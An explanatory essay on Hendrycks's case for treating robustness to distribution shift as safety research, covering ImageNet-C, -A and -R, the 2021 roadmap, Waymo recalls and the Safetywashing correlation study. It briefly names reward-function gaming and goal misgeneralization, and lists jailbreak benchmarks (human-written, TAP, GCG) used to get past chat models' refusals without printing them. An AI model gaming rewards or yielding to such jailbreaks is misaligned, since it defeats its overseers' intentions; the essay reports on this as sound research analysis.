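# Dan Hendrycks's case for treating robustness to distribution shift as AI safety research

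## What did Hendrycks mean by robustness, and what had he measured?

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, published a list of open safety problems in machine learning (ML) with three co-authors from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. The list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), sorts them into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors used "robustness" to mean a system's capacity to withstand hazards such as deliberate attackers, unusual situations and Black Swans, Nassim Taleb's name for rare, high-impact events outside prior experience. Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has taught the same four-part division to newcomers.

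Before the 2021 list appeared, Hendrycks had spent several years measuring how image-recognition models behave when pictures differ from the ones they learned from. "Robustness" in the list covers much more than he had measured.

### Distribution shift

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a distribution, meaning a range of possible inputs and how often each one occurs. Developers usually hold back some of the examples to test the finished model, so the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well the model will handle other kinds of input.

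A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings produces much worse transcripts in a noisy room, yet often assigns them high confidence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues reported this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and some of them had seen it in their own speech systems. Researchers call the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use distribution shift. A model is robust to a shift if the shift does little harm to its performance.

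### Three tests made from pictures

Hendrycks's best-known tests all start from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes. Progress on ImageNet had been so fast that some researchers called the best classifiers superhuman. AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, are the two ImageNet classifiers used as reference points below. The scores in these papers come from models built between 2012 and 2021, and present-day models do far better on much of the same material.

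*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of deliberately damaged copies of ImageNet's validation images. It uses 15 types of corruption from four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of each image. The paper calls these common corruptions, meaning ordinary damage that leaves the subject of a picture recognisable to people. Because the objects and their labels stay the same, the test isolates the effect of image quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because they wanted to measure how well a model performs on kinds of damage it was not trained on.

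Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mix unlike things. The paper therefore divides a model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

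ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it was also much better than AlexNet on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a relative score, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50's relative score was 105.0, meaning that corruption added slightly more errors to its total than to AlexNet's. From AlexNet to ResNet, three years of better networks had reduced errors overall but added almost no resistance to corruption itself. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network tested in the same paper, was a partial exception, with an mCE of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1.

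The paper also draws a distinction that returns in the 2021 list. Corruption robustness is an average, the expected accuracy over damage that nobody chose with the model in mind:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\,\right]$$

Adversarial robustness means keeping correct behaviour when someone, or another system, searches for inputs that cause errors. Its usual formula takes a minimum in place of the average:

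$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

The attacker picks the worst change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$. A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that one defence against attackers made a network considerably steadier under ordinary noise, blur and weather, even though other researchers had already broken the defence.

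ImageNet-A tests classifiers on unaltered photographs, which might go wrong in ways that artificial fog does not. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected images from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They discarded every image that either network classified correctly in any of ten crops, and every image where either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear and picked clear, single-subject pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the hand selection left 80. The finished set holds 7,500 images in 200 classes, chosen so that a mistake would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle.

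A ResNet-50 newly trained by the team scored about 2% on this set. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on ImageNet's normal pictures of the same classes, and the team estimated human accuracy on the hard set at roughly 90%. The filter almost guaranteed a low score for ResNet-50. The more important finding is that other networks, which had no part in the selection, misclassified most of the same pictures. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer with quite a different internal design, scored 28.2%.

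Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that the models shared weaknesses, and they described several after looking through tens of thousands of candidate images. Classifiers relied on colour, texture and background. For example, they associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They labelled the same swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. Pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data helped only somewhat, raising ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4%.

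A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified input that someone selected because models get it wrong. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly pictures because at least one network recognised the insect or came close. ImageNet-A therefore measures how badly models do on the difficult pictures that remain, not how often they encounter such pictures in use.

ImageNet-R, the last of the three, changes how objects are depicted. ImageNet's annotators were instructed to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 cartoons, embroideries, sculptures, origami figures, tattoos, toys and other renditions, covering 200 ImageNet classes. Crowd workers and then graduate students checked the labels. This rendition shift removes an object's familiar surface texture but keeps its shape, so it tests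 how well a model recognises the object without that texture. People recognise line drawings as quickly as photographs, but ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary pictures of those classes to 63.9% on the renditions.

Data augmentation, or training on deliberately distorted copies of the pictures, brought the error down only to 53.2% in its best combination, while a tenfold increase in labelled photographs barely changed it. A larger network first trained on about a billion Instagram images did far better, with its error falling from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram is full of artistic renditions, so the researchers could not tell whether ImageNet-R was still a distribution shift for that model. Any test of distribution shift can have this problem, because the shift is a relation between two sets of data and the test can stop measuring it once similar material enters the training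 set.

The 2020 paper is also the best evidence against treating robustness as one quantity, because no method it tested helped with every shift. Hendrycks and his coauthors collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on those, which supports the use of artificial corruptions. But augmentation did almost nothing for a model trained to identify types of shop in North American street photographs and then tested on French ones. Its error rate rose from about 27% on the North American photographs to 57% on the French ones.

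### From one problem to four areas

Researchers treated such failures as a safety problem before the image tests existed. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed five research problems about accidents: harmful side effects, the gaming of reward functions, oversight that takes too many resources to carry out often, dangerous exploration, and robustness to distributional change. Two of the colleagues, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, were later co-authors of Hendrycks's. The group's running example was an imaginary cleaning robot, which might use harsh factory chemicals in an office or wash the office pets with soap because it had never seen a pet.

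"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution a model meets in use. Its goal was for the model to often perform well on $p^*$ and to recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second part addressed the worry about silent failure, where a system makes mistakes with full confidence and nobody checks.

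A statistical method partly solves this problem. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, one can estimate performance on the new distribution by weighting each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the weights vary wildly unless the two distributions are close together, and that nobody can test the assumption that the right answers stay the same, so the method may itself fail silently. Hendrycks's tests required no assumption about how the world will change, because they measured accuracy directly on samples of changed data. Their results, however, cover only the changes somebody thought to collect.

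A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small simulated environments from DeepMind and divided safety problems into specification and robustness. In a specification problem, the reward the agent sees differs from what its designers want. In a robustness problem, the two agree, but the agent can still behave unsafely. The paper classed both distributional shift and adversaries as robustness problems.

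In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) describes robustness and anomaly detection as dual problems, "withstanding change" and "detecting change", and groups them under reliability. The pair closely matches the two-part goal of 2016. He had also measured detection. A companion to ImageNet-A contains 2,000 pictures of things outside the classes a model knows, and ResNet-50's confidence scores separated them from familiar pictures no better than chance. The thesis came out after the 2021 list and reprints a version of it as a chapter, so it shows how Hendrycks arranged the research in hindsight.

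The 2021 list, which its authors call a roadmap, puts the two halves in different areas:

- Robustness covers withstanding hazards.
- Monitoring covers identifying them, through anomaly detection, honest and well-calibrated outputs, and the search for hidden functions in a model.
- Alignment covers giving systems objectives that reflect human values and having them pursue those objectives safely.
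- Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people run these systems, including cyber defence and the quality of institutional decisions.

An appendix to the roadmap explains the logic using the example of a wet floor. The danger depends on how common wet floors are, how often people walk on them, and how badly a fall hurts. A fan that dries the floor represents systemic safety, a warning sign represents monitoring, and a young adult who falls without getting hurt represents robustness. The example leaves out alignment, which is meant to make the system itself less of a hazard.

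Hendrycks and colleagues combine the areas in a Swiss cheese model, familiar from accident research. Each area is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The model supports work on all four areas at once, because a system with good objectives may still misbehave in a strange situation or under attack. The authors call their drawing highly simplified, and it does not specify how thick each slice is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered only accidents. The roadmap's scope is wider, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also notes, because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

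The roadmap divides robustness into two parts. The first, Black Swans and tail risks, covers unpredictable events that no one intends. Many of these belong to a long tail, meaning the many kinds of event that are each rare but together account for a large share of failures or harm. Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a summary for general readers, illustrated them with road scenes such as an ambulance in front of a green light, a pedestrian's reflection, and a person half hidden by a board carried on their back. The second part, adversaries, covers deliberate attacks, such as malware altered to slip past a detector. The division resembles the one between average and worst case in the ImageNet-C paper, although a once-in-a-century event is far more unusual than ordinary fog. Hendrycks and his coauthors thought that work on the two parts might eventually merge, since a system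 built to withstand the worst possible attack may also cope better with rare events that no one intends.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the image tests a small place. They cite ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, along with WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, as existing benchmarks that researchers could add to. They cite the ImageNet-A paper only when discussing adversaries. For the next round of tests, they wanted shifts extreme enough to cause large drops in accuracy, including some that people find hard. They also wanted simulated worlds where sudden shocks change everything that follows, or where a system's own outputs feed back into its surroundings.

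They also wanted researchers to look beyond classification, where a failure is a wrong label. Their example is a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city. The roadmap calls this a competent error. It is now more often called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. None of the three image tests can detect it, because mislabeling a foggy photograph is a loss of competence, and an image classifier has no goal.

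## Why should failure on unusual inputs count as a safety problem?

Mislabelling a foggy photograph harms nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such errors as a safety problem because of the places where people put machine-learning systems to work, and they argue the point in a few paragraphs of the 2021 roadmap. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. High-stakes settings contain rare events that matter a great deal. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Stop signs are a humbler example. Drivers meet them tilted, half hidden or on an LED panel, and should ignore them on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.
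2. More data has not removed these failures. Models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still mishandle unusual road scenes.
3. Human-level robustness is not enough, since even large groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.
4. Incentives reward only partial robustness. Companies have reasons to prepare for common trouble, and few to prepare for events outside anyone's experience.
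5. Future systems will work in larger and more closely connected settings with more feedback loops, which will produce more extreme events than those of today.

Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that systems in settings dominated by rare events must be "unusually robust".

Only the claim about driving data is direct evidence about machine learning, and it comes from a 2021 presentation by the carmaker Tesla. The list of stop signs shows how varied a simple object can be, but it doesn't include how many errors any variant caused. The Flash Crash was a real event involving automated systems, but the roadmap uses it to make a point about computer systems in general.

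In the financial crisis and the pandemic, institutions failed to foresee or contain a disaster. These analogies give little evidence of how well a model must see to drive safely. They also fit poorly with Hendrycks's own three image tests, because people do well on those tests. A model could match human accuracy on all three and still fall short of the roadmap's standard.

The roadmap cites a 1998 report on strengthening buildings against earthquakes to support its claim about incentives. The roadmap's introduction adds the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in haste to keep up with a competitor and which crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. These examples are good evidence that companies under pressure neglect rare dangers, but they come from other industries. The claim about connected systems is a forecast.

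The case for calling this work "safety" research depends most on these two premises. If customers reliably paid for good behaviour on rare inputs, ordinary product engineering would supply it. Hendrycks and his co-authors define ML safety research broadly, as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. Within that field, they focus on problems that greater capabilities are likely to worsen, or that are likely to become harder this decade for some other reason. The five premises don't settle whether larger models reduce this particular problem, which is an empirical question.

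### Risk, vulnerability and nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, used a formula from general risk analysis to connect the four areas of the roadmap with harm:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them when they do. A driver reduces the hazard by going slower, exposure by choosing safer roads and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. In the roadmap's wet-floor example, vulnerability is the frailty of the person who slips. Robustness research tries to reduce vulnerability by making the system cope better with strange inputs, which remain as strange and as frequent as before.

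The equation shows how its three factors combine. A fragile model is harmless if it never receives the inputs that break it, so an operator who cannot make a model more robust can sometimes keep those inputs away from it. The equation cannot be used to calculate an amount of risk, because none of the factors has a unit, and Hendrycks and Mazeika state that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction".

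Reliability is easier to put into numbers. If a system succeeds with probability $p$, Hendrycks and Mazeika give it $k$ "nines of reliability", where

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A success rate of 90% has one nine, and a rate of 99.99% has four. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, so going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of every ten failures, even though the change can look trivial as a percentage.

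The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a system receives a million inputs, of which 99% are ordinary and 1% unusual.

| Inputs | Number | Accuracy | Nines | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 99.99% | 4.0 | 99 |
| Unusual | 10,000 | 80% | 0.7 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 2.7 | 2,099 |

Overall accuracy is 99.8%, but about 95% of the errors come from the 1% of inputs that are unusual. Per million inputs, raising accuracy on the unusual ones from 80% to 90% would prevent 1,000 errors, while raising accuracy on the ordinary ones from 99.99% to 99.999% would prevent 89.

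If the system instead handled unusual inputs with 99% accuracy, they would cause 100 errors, about as many as ordinary inputs do. Hendrycks's image tests measure only accuracy on certain kinds of unusual input, not how often such inputs occur or how much harm each error does.

### What driverless cars show

The roadmap's only direct evidence is about driving, and it dates from 2021. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since put thousands of driverless cars on American roads. It has also filed several recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A recall of these cars usually means a software update.

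One recall concerns school buses. When a school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. The recall closely resembles an example in the roadmap, which lists the side of a bus among the places where a car should sometimes disregard a stop sign.

Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Their software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and it then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

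This case only weakly supports the premise about rare events. School buses are common, and the cars had responded to them correctly before driving on. The problem began with a software change rather than a change in the world. It looks more like what the roadmap calls a competent error, in which a system skilfully carries out the wrong routine.

The Waymo case is more relevant to a remark in the roadmap's introduction that machine-learning systems "cannot become error-free with short code patches". Waymo had installed a fix in every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta had documented six. Waymo replied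 that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). The inquiry has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

At least one of the Waymo cars that passed a stopped school bus did so after a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's request for help was the sort of safeguard that the roadmap classifies as monitoring, and it failed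 because a person gave the wrong answer. The incident also supports the claim that human performance is too low a standard, more directly than a financial crisis does.

Freeway construction zones fit the long-tail premise better. Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The clustering also matters because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. If one car mishandles an unusual road layout, several others can do the same that day, whereas human drivers vary more in their mistakes.

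A third recall shows why the risk equation separates exposure from vulnerability. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This made the fleet safer by reducing its exposure to floodwater, but the cars remained just as vulnerable to it while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

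These failures can occur even when a system's average safety record is good. In a statement in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, put the company's rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth that of human drivers. The figure is Waymo's own, but the recalls don't contradict it, since cars can have an excellent average over all driving and still fail repeatedly in particular situations.

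Waymo's conduct also complicates the premise about incentives. The company found the first school-bus incident through its own monitoring, issued a fix before anyone was hurt, and restricted freeway driving after the construction events. It had strong reasons to act once a failure appeared on a public road. But the roadmap is concerned with failures that have not appeared yet, and the recalls provide no evidence about how companies handle those.

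### How the course teaches the argument

Hendrycks turned the roadmap into a course, Intro to ML Safety, which the Center for AI Safety released online in 2022 for people who already knew some machine learning. Students learn the risk equation early, in a unit on safety engineering with lectures on risk decomposition, accident models and Black Swans. The Black Swans lecture covers long-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme events can outweigh all the others combined.

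The robustness unit follows, with one lecture on adversaries and another on "Black Swan robustness". The second lecture is about stress tests, and its main examples are Hendrycks's image sets ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. It also includes ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, and Adversarial NLI, a language test made of questions that people wrote to make models answer wrongly.

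Most of the remedies are forms of data augmentation. AugMix distorts a training picture in several random ways, blends the results, and trains the network to give consistent answers across the versions. PixMix blends training pictures with intricate images such as fractals. Both methods aim to prepare a network for unfamiliar kinds of damage by training it on a wide variety of other kinds. In his thesis, Hendrycks describes AugMix as the best method of its time for corruption robustness. He calls PixMix nearly Pareto-optimal on five safety measures (corruptions, adversaries, consistency, calibration and anomaly detection), meaning that rival methods could hardly beat it on one without losing on another.

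An engineer from the oil and gas industry who worked through the lectures reviewed them on the forum LessWrong in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer liked the course's borrowing from industrial safety and its emphasis on rare, severe events, but had trouble connecting the lectures to either.

One difficulty was that the reviewer took "vulnerability" in the risk equation to mean how severe an accident is, and could not see how a model's ability to handle new settings would change that. The wet-floor example invites this confusion because the person whose robustness matters is also the person who gets hurt. When a driverless car misreads a street, the software makes the error, but a pedestrian may be hurt. Better robustness would make the accident less likely, not less severe. The equation still works if one treats the software as the vulnerable party and the unusual street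 as the hazard, but the reviewer's preferred version, probability times severity, is simpler here.

The reviewer also thought many of the examples were too specific to image classifiers. Deliberately caricaturing the work, the reviewer doubted that rotating pictures would help anyone align a future artificial general intelligence. Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, agreed in a reply included in the review, but added that such techniques "can provide insight" into what general robustness will require.

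This defence is modest because it no longer claims that the techniques themselves will carry over. Some of the insight is real. Hendrycks's tests had already shown that data augmentation could help with blurry photographs and do almost nothing for street scenes from another country, so anyone trying to make a different kind of system robust has reason to expect similar surprises. It is much harder to say whether the lesson extends to the general intelligence the reviewer had in mind.

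Woodside's reply does not address the reviewer's complaint about Black Swans. The reviewer thought both robustness lectures were mostly about adversarial training, and saw nothing in the second that looked like an extreme stressor and no failure that looked more severe than the others. The coursework may have added to this impression. In one eight-week version of the course, the required research paper and the coding exercise for the robustness week both dealt with adversarial attacks, while the papers behind the image tests were optional reading.

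Part of this complaint can be answered. A test can measure a dangerous weakness without being dangerous, as a crash test does. In the risk equation, a picture set measures vulnerability, while severity depends on the setting where the model is used. But a Black Swan must also lie outside prior experience, and fog, sculptures and motorway cones do not. According to the roadmap's appendix, a few people knew the 1987 stock-market crash was possible, but it came as a complete surprise to nearly everyone else. A published list of 15 corruptions cannot surprise anyone in that way. The image sets sample the long tail, so the name "Black Swan robustness" overstates what they measure.

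## Does robustness improve anyway as models become more capable?

The roadmap's premises do not settle whether larger and better models will learn to handle unusual inputs without help from safety researchers. This matters because Hendrycks and colleagues limited the roadmap to problems likely to get harder, through greater capabilities or for other reasons.

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety has a stricter rule for its own research. According to its web page *AI Safety Research*, the center does not pursue work that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities, the broad competence that raises scores on most tests at once. Hendrycks explains the worry behind this rule in his textbook, under the heading *safety and general capabilities*. More capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but progress in capabilities can also create new dangers. He therefore advises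 researchers to watch the capabilities externalities of their work, meaning gains in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect.

If size and more data alone led each new generation of models to make fewer mistakes on unusual inputs, robustness would fail the roadmap's rule. The exception would be if the world became stranger faster than models improved, which might happen given the roadmap's premise about connected systems. Robustness would also fit badly with the center's rule, because the surest way to work on it would be to build a more capable model. The center's rule would still allow a method that helped only with unusual inputs, but that method would have fewer and fewer mistakes to fix.

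### Accuracy and effective robustness

A model can become "more robust" in two senses. Its accuracy on changed inputs can rise, or that accuracy can rise by more than one would expect from its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on changed ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the changed pictures, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, compared with only five for model A.

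To separate the two senses, the team took 78 standard ImageNet models and fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts a model's accuracy on changed pictures from its accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed one. The relative corruption score in the ImageNet-C paper had a similar purpose. A method can raise $\rho$ just by making a model worse on ordinary pictures, so the team also checked whether each method raised accuracy on the changed pictures.

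The team included Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the roadmap a year later. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions, mainly to learn whether resistance to synthetic damage, such as added blur, carries over to natural shifts in unmodified photographs. This resistance mostly did not carry over. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05.

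This seems to conflict with Hendrycks's finding that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on naturally blurry photographs. But blur is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, while the photographs in ImageNetV2 differ from the originals in subtler ways that nobody designed. Some training methods did transfer to the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, where two kinds of data augmentation together gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. Whether a gain on one shift carries over to another seems to depend on how similar the shifts are.

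Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, the best such model narrowed the usual drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than its standard accuracy predicted. On ImageNet-R, extra data improved results by as much as 29.1 points. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, smaller subsets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. They suspected that variety matters more than quantity, but could not establish this from their experiments.

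In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues then looked at more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for foggy versions of small pictures, and 0.984 for satellite images taken several years after the training images. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model up the line but not above it.

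In this result, ordinary progress makes models more accurate on shifted data with no special effort. They are still less accurate there than on familiar data, because the line runs below the point where the two would be equal. For safety, the gain in accuracy matters more than the remaining gap, since harm depends on how many errors a system makes on unusual inputs. By that standard, robustness to many shifts did improve with capability.

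The exceptions are troubling, though. In one of the data sets, models must find tumours in tissue samples. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. A hospital that chose its model by ordinary test scores would not detect either problem.

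In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. It did much better than ImageNet-trained models on the standard tests of distribution shift, so broad training appeared to have produced robustness that years of specialised methods had not.

### The "Safetywashing" correlations

Hendrycks later asked the same question about safety tests in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on such tests follow general capabilities. Hendrycks, the paper's last author, contributed the idea and made the main decisions about its framing. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

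For language models, the calculation has three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, in a table $B$ with one row per model. Rescale each column so that every test has the same mean and spread.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. Call these weights $PC_1$. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

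$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the scores on a safety test. This compares only the order of the models. A correlation of 100% means that both measures rank the models identically, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

The result is the safety test's capabilities correlation. A single score is a reasonable but incomplete summary of general ability. It captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models and 78% among the 27 base models, which had not been tuned for conversation.

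For vision models, the team skipped the first two steps and measured capabilities by accuracy on ImageNet. "General capabilities" therefore has a much narrower meaning here. It refers to skill at the same kind of task that ImageNet-A tests with harder photographs.

| Test | What it contains | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs that fooled ResNet-50 | 97.9% |
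| Adversarial NLI | Language questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% |
| PGD | Small image changes computed to fool a given model | −41.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts written by people to get past a chat model's refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts written by another language model | −42.8% |
| GCG | Strings of text found by automated search | −28.4% |

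Ren and colleagues regarded correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Adversarial NLI is thus as closely correlated with general capabilities as those mathematics sections are with each other, and vision models rank in nearly the same order on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet.

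Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, concluded that these two tests may have measured something distinct from capabilities in earlier models but no longer appear to. In their introduction, they name robustness to distribution shift as a line of research that may not be distinct enough from capabilities, citing as their example the paper on ImageNet-A, a test Hendrycks had built.

The evidence is narrower than the suggestion, since the correlations cover only one of the three image tests described earlier, ImageNet-A. Ren and colleagues also cite AugMix, PixMix and the ImageNet-R paper as work that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. This is compatible with the correlations, because scores on a test can closely follow capabilities across many models even when a particular training method raises one model's score without changing its other abilities.

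Ren and colleagues partly explain how the difference became blurred. They say early research on corruptions, such as the ImageNet-C paper, used measures that controlled for a model's ordinary accuracy. Later work, such as CLIP, shifted towards plain accuracy, on which any better model scores higher.

The negative correlations need more caution. The ImageNet-A figure comes from 63 standard models, while the PGD figure comes from 64 models, almost all of them trained on adversarial attacks. Many of those 64 are copies of the same few networks trained against increasingly strong attacks. Such training usually makes a network harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. This alone could produce a negative correlation, so the PGD figure does not show that larger models are easier to attack.

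The jailbreak results have a different weakness, which is that the attacks were not tailored to each model. PGD computes a new attack for each model, but the three jailbreak sets consist of prompts prepared in advance and reused on every model. So for language models, the paper's conclusion that resistance to "dynamic" attacks has little to do with capabilities is based on attacks that did not adapt. A weak model may also score well because it cannot carry out a harmful request even when it complies. Even so, these results, unlike those for ImageNet-A, give no sign that robustness improves with capability.

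### What a high correlation leaves open

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) on the forum LessWrong, argues that problems highly correlated with capabilities will shrink as models improve. It concludes that safety researchers should leave those problems to others and work on problems that scale does not solve.

A correlation between rankings is not enough to support this conclusion. If five models, in order of capability, score 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% on unusual inputs, the correlation is 100%, but the best model still fails more than a third of the time. A commenter called nostalgebraist made the related point that the spread of absolute scores also matters. If weak and strong models score almost the same, nobody can pass off a stronger model as a large advance in safety. The post's lead author, adamk, agreed that a targeted method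 might then achieve far more than added capability would, and that the paper could have explained this.

The objection has little force against ImageNet-A, where scores vary widely. Taori and colleagues found that models worse than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for better models each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They attributed this change in the trend to the filtering against ResNet-50.

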